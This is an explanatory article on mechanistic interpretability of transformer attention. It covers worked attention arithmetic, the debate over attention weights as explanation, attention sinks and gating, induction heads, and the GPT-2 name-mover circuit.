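# What transformer attention computes: the competing accounts and the evidence

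## What does an attention layer do, and what is left to explain?

In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, attention is the operation that moves information between positions in a text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The paper's one-line formula for attention has changed little since, but researchers disagree about what trained models use it for. They have described trained attention as matching and copying, satisfying constraints, checking statements for consistency, recalling from memory, updating beliefs, and fitting a small model to the examples in a prompt.

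### From text to the next token

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token; in large models the count can run to tens of thousands. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it. Apart from a rescaling step before each layer, the state of a position at the end is a plain sum:

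final vector = token's starting vector + outputs of all attention layers + outputs of all MLP layers

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. In the original design it expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. After the final layer, the model compares the last position's vector with one stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, a raw score for that token coming next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, and the text it adds this way is called the completion.

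Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it could learn is which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding only MLP layers would not let it use earlier tokens, because MLP layers process each position separately. So whenever a completion depends on anything earlier than the current token, attention carried that information to the current position.

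### One attention head by hand

An attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors. The query encodes what the position should look for, the key encodes what other positions can match it on, and the value is what the position passes on if it is matched. With all the queries stacked into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, and with d as the length of a query, the head computes

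softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

In the text "Cats chase mice", a head whose queries and keys have four numbers might have the query (2, 2, 0, 0) at "mice" and the keys (1, 1, 0, 0) at "Cats", (1, 0, 0, 0) at "chase" and (0, 0, 1, 1) at "mice". The dot product of the query with each key is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives attention scores of 2, 1 and 0.

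Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The three powers are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, they sum to 11.107, and the attention weights come out at about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Now let the values be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The head takes their weighted average:

0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335)

A fourth matrix maps this result back to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the vector at "mice". The added vector is computed mostly from the vector at "Cats".

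Dividing by √d spreads the attention weights more evenly across positions. Without it, the head's scores of 4, 2 and 0 would have given weights of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which is much closer to picking a single position. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With their d of 64, the raw scores would have a standard deviation of 8. The researchers suspected that scores this large would saturate the softmax and leave almost no gradient for training.

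Language models also apply a causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones. The model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, and softmax turns those into weights of exactly zero. If the text continued with a fourth token, "quietly", the query at "mice" could not draw on it, however well its key matched. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the token it is supposed to predict.

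Nothing in the formula depends on word order either. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that self-attention without a mask or position signal is permutation equivariant, which means that shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Transformers therefore need a separate signal for position, and the original design added sine and cosine waves of different frequencies to the token vectors.

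The original model had eight heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to each head independently adding its own output to the residual stream. They also separated the part of a head that determines where it attends (the QK circuit) from the part that determines what it writes from there (the OV circuit). Newer models use less memory for keys and values. Llama 3 shares them between heads and DeepSeek-V3 stores them in compressed form, but the steps of scoring, softmax and weighted average are the same.

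### Why the formula does not settle the question

Anyone with a model's weights can repeat the calculation above for every head and every prompt, to any precision. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call it a strange feature of the field that researchers know essentially everything about how a network is implemented and can intervene on any part of it, yet still do not understand it. On their view, an explanation has to compress what it explains in a way that helps someone predict new cases. By that standard, a printout of ten billion multiplications would not be an explanation, even though it would be perfectly accurate, because it would compress nothing.

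In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, which give us a way to say what is still unexplained. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies them to language models. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, the problem it solves is addition, and the rules of addition explain why the order of the items doesn't affect the bill. At the algorithmic level, it follows some procedure, such as adding digit by digit and carrying. At the implementation level, it is made of gears or transistors.

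For attention, the bottom level is the arithmetic described in the previous section. The middle level is the procedure a trained head carries out with that arithmetic, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. The top level is the problem the procedure solves, such as predicting text that repeats itself. Ku and colleagues place these copying heads at the bottom level, implementation, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve that level for matrix multiplication and the hardware that runs it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's division suits attention better, because all heads share the same arithmetic but differ in what they do with it.

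An account at the top level can make precise predictions without mentioning attention heads. In a 2024 study described by Ku and colleagues, McCoy and others reasoned from the training objective alone. They predicted that a system trained to predict text would do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency should be irrelevant. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, which appears less often in text. The result is good evidence about the problem the model was trained to solve, but it doesn't show how the model counts.

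So two accounts of attention at different levels can both be true. "This head copies the token that followed the current one last time" and "this layer approximates the best possible prediction for repetitive text" may describe the same weights. They conflict if the copying procedure and the best possible prediction would give different answers on some prompt, and the model's output on that prompt then counts against at least one of them. Accounts at the algorithmic level can also conflict when they predict all the same outputs, because they may differ on the intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match too.

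### A dispute about two algorithms

Addition modulo 59 gives an example of such a conflict. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small one-layer transformers on this task and found that the networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. They reported two different algorithms for computing the answer from these positions.

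In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. That requires multiplying features of one number by features of the other, which attention can do because its weights multiply its values. In Pizza, the network averages the two points and works out the answer from the direction of their midpoint. For points at angles A and B, this midpoint lies at a distance of |cos((A − B)/2)| from the centre. Pizza, unlike Clock, should therefore give weaker logits for the correct answer when the two numbers lie far apart on the circle.

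Zhong and colleagues tested this difference. In a network with attention weights fixed to be uniform, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits once they isolated a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A network with learned attention showed no such dependence on distance, and they classed it as a Clock.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the second half of this. They downloaded the trained networks of Zhong and colleagues and studied whole groups of neurons that respond at the same frequency, whereas earlier work had looked at neurons one by one. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the same filled disc, the shape Pizza predicts. The neurons of the supposed Clock also responded most strongly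 when the two numbers were close together. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

I find no reason in these results to doubt the disc.

A single-algorithm account still has to accommodate the difference in outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction. It argues that the networks use different circuits but share a more abstract solution, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from several partial clues about it. The measurements by Zhong and colleagues fit this analysis, since their uniform-attention network reached 32.8% accuracy with one circle and 91.4% with three.

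The two algorithms are hard to tell apart even in a one-layer network that adds two numbers, so claims about large language models deserve some caution. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give a more general reason for caution. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several different algorithms passed the same causal tests. These networks were tiny and had no attention, so the result does not show how common the problem is in language models. It does show that an account can pass an intervention test without being the only one that would.

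### The tools of evidence

Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights can serve as explanations. Most evidence now comes from other methods, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal states or attention weights. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Later layers may never read that information, or the probe may rely on something correlated with it, such as word frequency. A sufficiently powerful probe can even compute the property itself. As a safeguard, researchers can train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. A failed probe is weak evidence too, since the information may be there in a form the probe cannot read.

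In ablation, researchers remove a component's output and measure how the model's behaviour changes. They either set the output to zero or replace it with its average over many texts, which is less likely to put the model in a state it never normally enters. If performance drops, the model needed the component under those conditions. If performance doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, and Kadem and Zheng (2026) give two reasons in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. When two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large one. Later components can also compensate for a missing head.

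Patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run. For example, researchers can run a model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", save one head's output, and insert it while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the logits shift from Paris towards Rome, that head carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching doesn't reveal information the prompts share, so the finding depends partly on which prompts are compared. Researchers can also patch everything outside a proposed circuit to test whether the circuit alone is sufficient.

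Steering adds a direction to the residual stream, or removes one, while the model runs. A common method subtracts the average state on prompts that the model answers from the average state on prompts that it refuses. Adding the difference makes refusals more likely. This is causal evidence that the model responds to the added direction, but it doesn't show that the model normally arrives at a refusal this way. Barez and colleagues add that steering can be brittle, and that a direction that works on one task may fail on another.

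A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature. Researchers don't need to start with a property in mind, as they usually do with probes and steering. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and these labels are hypotheses. The reconstruction is imperfect, and training again from a different random start can give a different dictionary.

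An attribution graph uses such features to trace how a model produces one token on one prompt. In the version Barez and colleagues describe, researchers replace the MLP layers with an approximation built from sparse features, then calculate how strongly each active feature feeds the next, up to the final logits. The method holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show what moved from one position to another but not why the head attended there.

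### Three tests for an account of attention

No single tool settles which account is right, so it makes sense to ask the same three things of each.

1. Does the account predict completions? It should say in advance which token the model will favour on prompts that nobody used to devise it. Barez and colleagues propose a simple measure for explanations in general: how much better people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it. An account that can describe any completion after the fact, whatever it was, fails here.

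2. Does it survive interventions? If a set of heads does what the account says, then removing them should damage the behaviour in question, and should damage it more than removing the same number of random heads. Keeping only those heads should preserve much of it. Unrelated behaviour should be left mostly alone, because a head whose removal breaks everything tells us little about any one job.

3. Does it hold beyond the prompts it was built on? A finding about one sentence template may be a finding about that template. Paraphrases, new subject matter and other models are the obvious checks. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often reports carefully selected examples or a narrow range of inputs and leaves out the failures, which makes this the test on which the record is thinnest.

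## Do attention weights show what the model used?

The simplest account of attention is that a high weight marks a word that mattered. In the worked example above, the head at "mice" put 0.665 of its weight on "Cats", so on this account the model mostly used "Cats" there. For years researchers published heat maps of attention weights based on this assumption, usually without testing it.

### Heads that follow grammar

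Early support came from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT has no causal mask. It reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in hidden words. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a grammar classifier that needed no training. For every word, it took the other word with the highest weight as the head's prediction, then compared these predictions with grammatical annotations of Wall Street Journal text.

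One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for always guessing the word at the best fixed distance. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7%. A third found an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a rule-based system. Choosing the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates these numbers a little, but not enough to explain gaps of more than 40 points. But no head did well at grammar as a whole. The best got 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

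Some of BERT's attention weights line up with grammatical relations, even though its pretraining did not use grammatical labels. This correlation between weights and annotations does not show whether BERT's predictions depend on the heads that produce those weights, and Clark and colleagues did not remove the heads to find out.

### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show what a model used. In most of their models, a recurrent network rather than a transformer processed the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then averaged those vectors, and a final layer turned the average into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital notes.

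"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, which were how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word (the gradient) and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the rank correlations were about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper then changed the weights while holding everything else fixed. Random shuffling often made little difference to the output. A search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals, but moved the output by at most 0.01, often succeeded. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was identifying diabetes from patients' notes, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and changing the weights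 did change the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without using the parameters that normally compute them. Nobody had shown that a trained model would ever produce such weights.

Their reply used four tests. In the first, they forced all attention weights to be equal. The models did almost as well as before on two news tasks, so those tasks were no use for testing attention either way. In the second, they retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary, and on some data they varied a lot. In the third, they passed the trained weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from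 0 to 1) of 0.905 with those weights, 0.888 with weights it learned for itself and 0.863 with equal weights. In the fourth, they trained complete models to give the original outputs with different weights. This worked, but the simpler network scored only 0.700 when given the new weights.

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles do. Jain and Wallace showed that different attention weights can produce the same output, so a heat map of the weights cannot be the only explanation for an answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed this with properly trained models. They also found that learned weights carry information about which words matter, and that substitute weights producing the same outputs usually lack it.

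### Why a large weight can mean little

Both sides studied a single attention layer, whereas a transformer has many layers of attention heads. The transformer's attention formula gives further reasons to doubt that a large weight shows what the model used.

A head adds up weights multiplied by values, so a large weight on a tiny value contributes almost nothing. Suppose the value at "Cats" in the earlier example were (0.01, 0) instead of (1, 0). The weight would still be 0.665, but the output would change from (0.755, 0.335) to about (0.097, 0.335), and most of it would come from "chase". Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of the whole product:

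contribution of position j = ‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Here αⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value after the head's output matrix.

In BERT, the attention weight on a token could differ greatly from the token's contribution. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP], a marker that separates passages. An even split of attention would have given each marker about 1/128. Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP] contributed little, because heads that gave it high weights also gave it short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP] and only −0.06 for ordinary words.

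Multiplying an attention weight by the vector's length still doesn't show whether later layers use the head's output. It also can't show whether a word counted for or against an answer, because softmax weights and lengths are never negative. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) treats showing this as a basic requirement for a faithful explanation.

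Attention weights also apply to vectors that, by the middle of a transformer, hold information earlier layers brought in from other positions. A high weight on "Cats" in layer 20 is therefore a weight on a mixture that may have little to do with cats. Jain and Wallace suspected the same problem in their recurrent networks. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word alone, the correlation between attention weights and the gradient measure on film reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65.

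### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to its function. Clark and colleagues suspected that BERT's heads put their weight on [SEP] in such cases. In the head that links objects to verbs, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP], and from layer 5 onwards small changes in attention to [SEP] barely affect BERT's predictions.

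In models that generate text, the usual target of this attention is the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named the pattern the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), after a memory-saving method failed. When Llama-2-13B kept the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which 1 is perfect, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

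The arithmetic of softmax explains the collapse. If a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token and that token is removed, every other weight becomes five times as large. The head then writes a strong mixture of tokens that previously had little weight.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens. In small models they trained, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps.

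Inside a trained model, the sink starts abruptly. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B the weight on the first token jumps around layer 2, the same layer where that token's vector becomes extremely long. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces such extreme values to a single layer. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the rescaling before each attention layer then leaves the first token with a short key and a short value. But the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries at other positions, so it still gets high scores.

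Two of their experiments come close to isolating the cause. In the first, they gave every head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to that key, with no loss in performance. In the second, they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each position independently, so the weights need not sum to one. In a model with one billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while validation loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. When they made the sigmoid weights sum to one in a smaller model, the sink came back.

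### Doing nothing, or a brake on mixing?

These results fit the view that a sink lets a head do nothing. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-text marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head writes a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this view with a proof that sinks are necessary for tasks whose output depends on a trigger.

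Barbero and colleagues also argue that networks need so many idle heads because sinks slow over-mixing. Each attention layer averages vectors from different positions, and after enough averaging the vectors become too similar to tell apart. If sinks do slow this process, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In 120-million-parameter models that Barbero and colleagues trained, sinks were nearly absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and common when they were longer.

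The evidence that larger models have more sinks is weaker than it looks. Gu and colleagues compared several model families using their lower threshold and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. A larger model might also have more sinks simply because more of its heads perform specialized functions that don't apply to most tokens.

In their most direct test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B and found that the change spread much further through the model once they removed the beginning-of-text marker. But in their own small models, removing a marker that had always been present in training raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in the same way, the change may have spread further because removing the marker broke the model.

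The two explanations are compatible, since a head that does nothing also doesn't mix information between tokens. They differ on why training favours such heads, and the context-length experiment is the best evidence that preventing over-mixing is part of the reason.

The suggestion that sinks store information for later use can't be right for the first token in a causal model, at least for information about the rest of the text. The causal mask prevents the first position from attending to any other, so its value vector is the same whatever follows. Sinks at other positions may be different. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that suppress a head's output from sinks that serve as shared communication, and notes that the two can look alike. In diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps, sinks move around during generation, and *Sink-Aware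 Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking them does little harm.

### Giving heads an off switch

If heads use the first token to do nothing, a built-in way to do nothing should make the sink unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each head:

gated output = head output × σ(XW)

The sigmoid σ turns its input into numbers between 0 and 1, X is the current position's vector, and W is a learned matrix. A gate near zero switches the head off. The gate reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. It also improved predictions, lowering perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 in a 15-billion-parameter model.

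OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a sink logit instead, an extra learned score in each head's softmax. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes it as a virtual key that absorbs weight and contributes no value. In the "Cats chase mice" example, a sink logit of 3 adds e³, about 20.086, to the three powers' sum of 11.107. The weights on the words drop to 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, and the head's output shrinks to about 36% of its former size. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a sink logit is equivalent to ordinary softmax followed by a gate. The gate's value is σ(log Σeˢ − b), where s runs over the ordinary scores and b is the sink logit, so the head writes almost nothing when no position scores highly.

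*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that a sink logit cut attention to the first position to 0.5% in a 124-million-parameter model. In gpt-oss-20b, 34% to 48% of all attention goes to the virtual key, which suggests roughly how much of an ordinary heat map may show heads doing nothing.

The off switch doesn't always remove the first-token sink, however. In the same 124-million-parameter experiments, two designs with a gate but no sink logit kept theirs. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the effect of gating in models of about a million parameters, which may be too small. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that some heads still used the first token as their sink even with a sink logit. The logit brought no consistent improvement, and the final design left it out.

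### What a weight is still good for

Attention weights record exactly which positions one head drew its input from and in what proportions, so they are direct evidence about the QK circuit. Understanding the OV circuit also requires the value vectors and, in a gated model, the gate. Gating may make heat maps more misleading on their own, because without the sink the weights sum to one across real words and look just as meaningful when the gate is shut.

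Low weights are often more informative than high ones. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, the lengths of the vectors being weighted typically stayed within about 22% of a head's average. A weight near zero therefore usually means that the head carried almost nothing from that position, although another head or an intermediate position may have carried the same information.

Attention weights are less useful for explaining why a model got something right or wrong. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that told a model not to say a certain word, and found that the average weight on that word was almost the same when the model said it anyway (0.011) as when it didn't (0.012).

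Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with interventions. For example, BERT might rely on its object-to-verb head to predict hidden verbs from their objects, and ablating the head would test this.

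## How do attention heads match and copy earlier text?

Neither attention weights nor ablation explains why a head attends to particular tokens or how it uses the information there. Elhage and colleagues looked for the answer in the weight matrices, working out which heads use other heads' outputs and what the heads compute together. Interpretability researchers call a group of components that work together a circuit. The circuit they understand best copies earlier text and, in its simplest form, consists of two heads.

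### Two matrices per head

A model uses a head's query and key matrices only in combination, and the same goes for its value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each pair into a single matrix. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at the attending position and xⱼ the residual stream at an earlier position. Leaving out the division by √d, the head computes

attention score = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

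vector written if all the weight goes to j = W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The first line is the QK circuit and the second is the OV circuit. The second line doesn't contain xᵢ, so a head that puts all its weight on one position writes the same vector whichever token it attends from.

This separation causes errors in models with only one attention layer. Suppose one head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit then raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay", so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors often. They also found that ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. These heads copied a token to places where it was plausible in general, regardless of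 how the text had used it before.

That check requires a second layer, where heads can use the output of earlier heads through the residual stream. An earlier head's output can feed into a later head's query (Q-composition), key (K-composition) or value (V-composition). V-composition chains two movements of information, so the pair acts much like one extra head. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, so its attention can depend on a token's surroundings as well as the token itself.

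### "Aunt Sally", position by position

The prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" should continue with "Sally". A head that matched the last token against earlier copies of itself would attend to the first "Aunt" and copy "Aunt". The two-head circuit avoids this by shifting the keys forward by one position. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses prev(X) for a feature meaning that the previous token was X, and say(X) for a feature that makes the model more likely to produce X.

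1. At "Sally", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back and writes prev(Aunt) into the residual stream. It does the same everywhere, so the first "Aunt" now carries prev(visiting) and the full stop carries prev(Sally).
2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches prev(Aunt).
3. The induction head's QK circuit compares this query with the key at each earlier position. "Sally" carries prev(Aunt), so it gets the highest score and most of the weight.
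4. The OV circuit turns the "Sally" feature it finds there into say(Sally) and adds that at the second "Aunt". The logit for "Sally" goes up.

The second and third steps rely on K-composition, because the induction head's key comes from what the previous-token head wrote. The rule is to predict B after A if B followed A earlier, and it works for any pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested it on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing English doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. For a copying rule, this is about as hard as a test of the first kind (predicting completions on new prompts) can be.

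Interventions also provide evidence that induction heads depend on previous-token heads. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), removing both previous-token heads from a model lowered one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

The two-head account is too simple for many real induction heads. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested a hypothesis close to it on a small model and found that it explained only 35% of the loss. A slightly more general hypothesis, which let information reach the heads by more paths, explained 89%. Elhage and colleagues later corrected one of their diagrams and found that two of their induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

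Some models get the same result with a different mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 has one that works on positions. An earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there, which is Q-composition. Both mechanisms give the same completion here, so we can't tell from the output which one a model used.

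### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer large models from the weights, so they defined induction heads by their behavior. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. They then tracked 34 transformers through training.

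In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using long contexts. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the loss at the 50th token of the context minus the loss at the 500th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 and stayed there. The change left a visible bump in the training curve. One-layer models had no bump and never formed induction heads.

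The models also got worse at some predictions, as the copying rule implies they should. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the change, a model predicted "Potter" less well than before because it now gave a higher probability to "Dursley".

Two things that happen together may have a common cause. To test this, Olsson and colleagues gave each head a learned number α that blends each key with the one before it:

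new key at j = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

This change provides the shift that normally requires a previous-token head. With it, one-layer models improved too and deeper ones improved earlier, as expected if induction heads drive the improvement. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads also eliminated almost all the benefit of context.

From this they argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. By "in-context learning" they meant only that later tokens are easier to predict. Whether the heads also drive learning a task from examples is a separate dispute. They called their evidence causal for small attention-only models but correlational for large models, and they had no ablations of their full-scale models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided some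 of the missing evidence. Ablating every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while ablating the same number of random heads had little effect.

When induction heads form depends partly on the training text. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the timing for a minimal task and a modified transformer, and found that the time they take to form grows with the square of the context length. *What Survives the Reset* grafted an induction circuit from a model with some earlier training (the donor) into a randomly initialized one. After 30 million words, the graft gave about 80% of the benefit of starting from the whole donor. The donor's advantage had almost gone by 300 million words, presumably because the other model had learned the same thing.

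### Why there are so many of them

Models have many induction heads, although one working head would be enough for the Aunt Sally prompt. Part of the reason may be that transformers have no built-in component for copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 4 in models with such a component, which also copied better.

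*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some of these heads need a longer stretch of matching text than others. If a story mentions both "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt Mary Sue", a head that matches only the last token has two candidates for what follows "Aunt", while one that matches a longer prefix may be able to distinguish them.

Attention heads also differ in what they copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token-level induction heads from concept-level ones, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word's meaning. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Copying nonsense strings, which have no meaning, depended on the token-level heads. Predicting whether a model will quote or paraphrase therefore requires knowing which heads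 are doing the copying.

### A circuit that chooses between two names

The sensible completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Plain induction would instead predict "the", the token that followed the earlier "to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes such sentences. The model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

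"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the logits with a refined form of patching. It replaced a head's output only along chosen paths to particular later components, rather than everywhere, to test whether one head affects another's query, key or value. It identified 26 heads of seven kinds.

| Kind of head | Active at | Attends mainly to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | token after the first "John" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
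| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | second "John" | token after the first "John" | sends a similar signal, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | copies the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
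| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | copies the name if the name movers are gone |

All three kinds of composition appear here. The induction heads use keys from the previous-token heads, and the S-inhibition heads pick up the duplicate signal through their values and then change the name movers' queries. The induction heads' output marks the position of the repeated name instead of supplying the next token, as it does in the Aunt Sally circuit.

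Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing all activations outside it with averages from similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary", measured as the difference between the two names' logits.

That number is limited evidence for the circuit, because a simpler version without the backup and negative heads did about as well on the same measure. When the researchers removed all the name movers from the full model, the preference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found was 87% of the original preference, so the circuit leaves out something that matters when some of its heads are removed.

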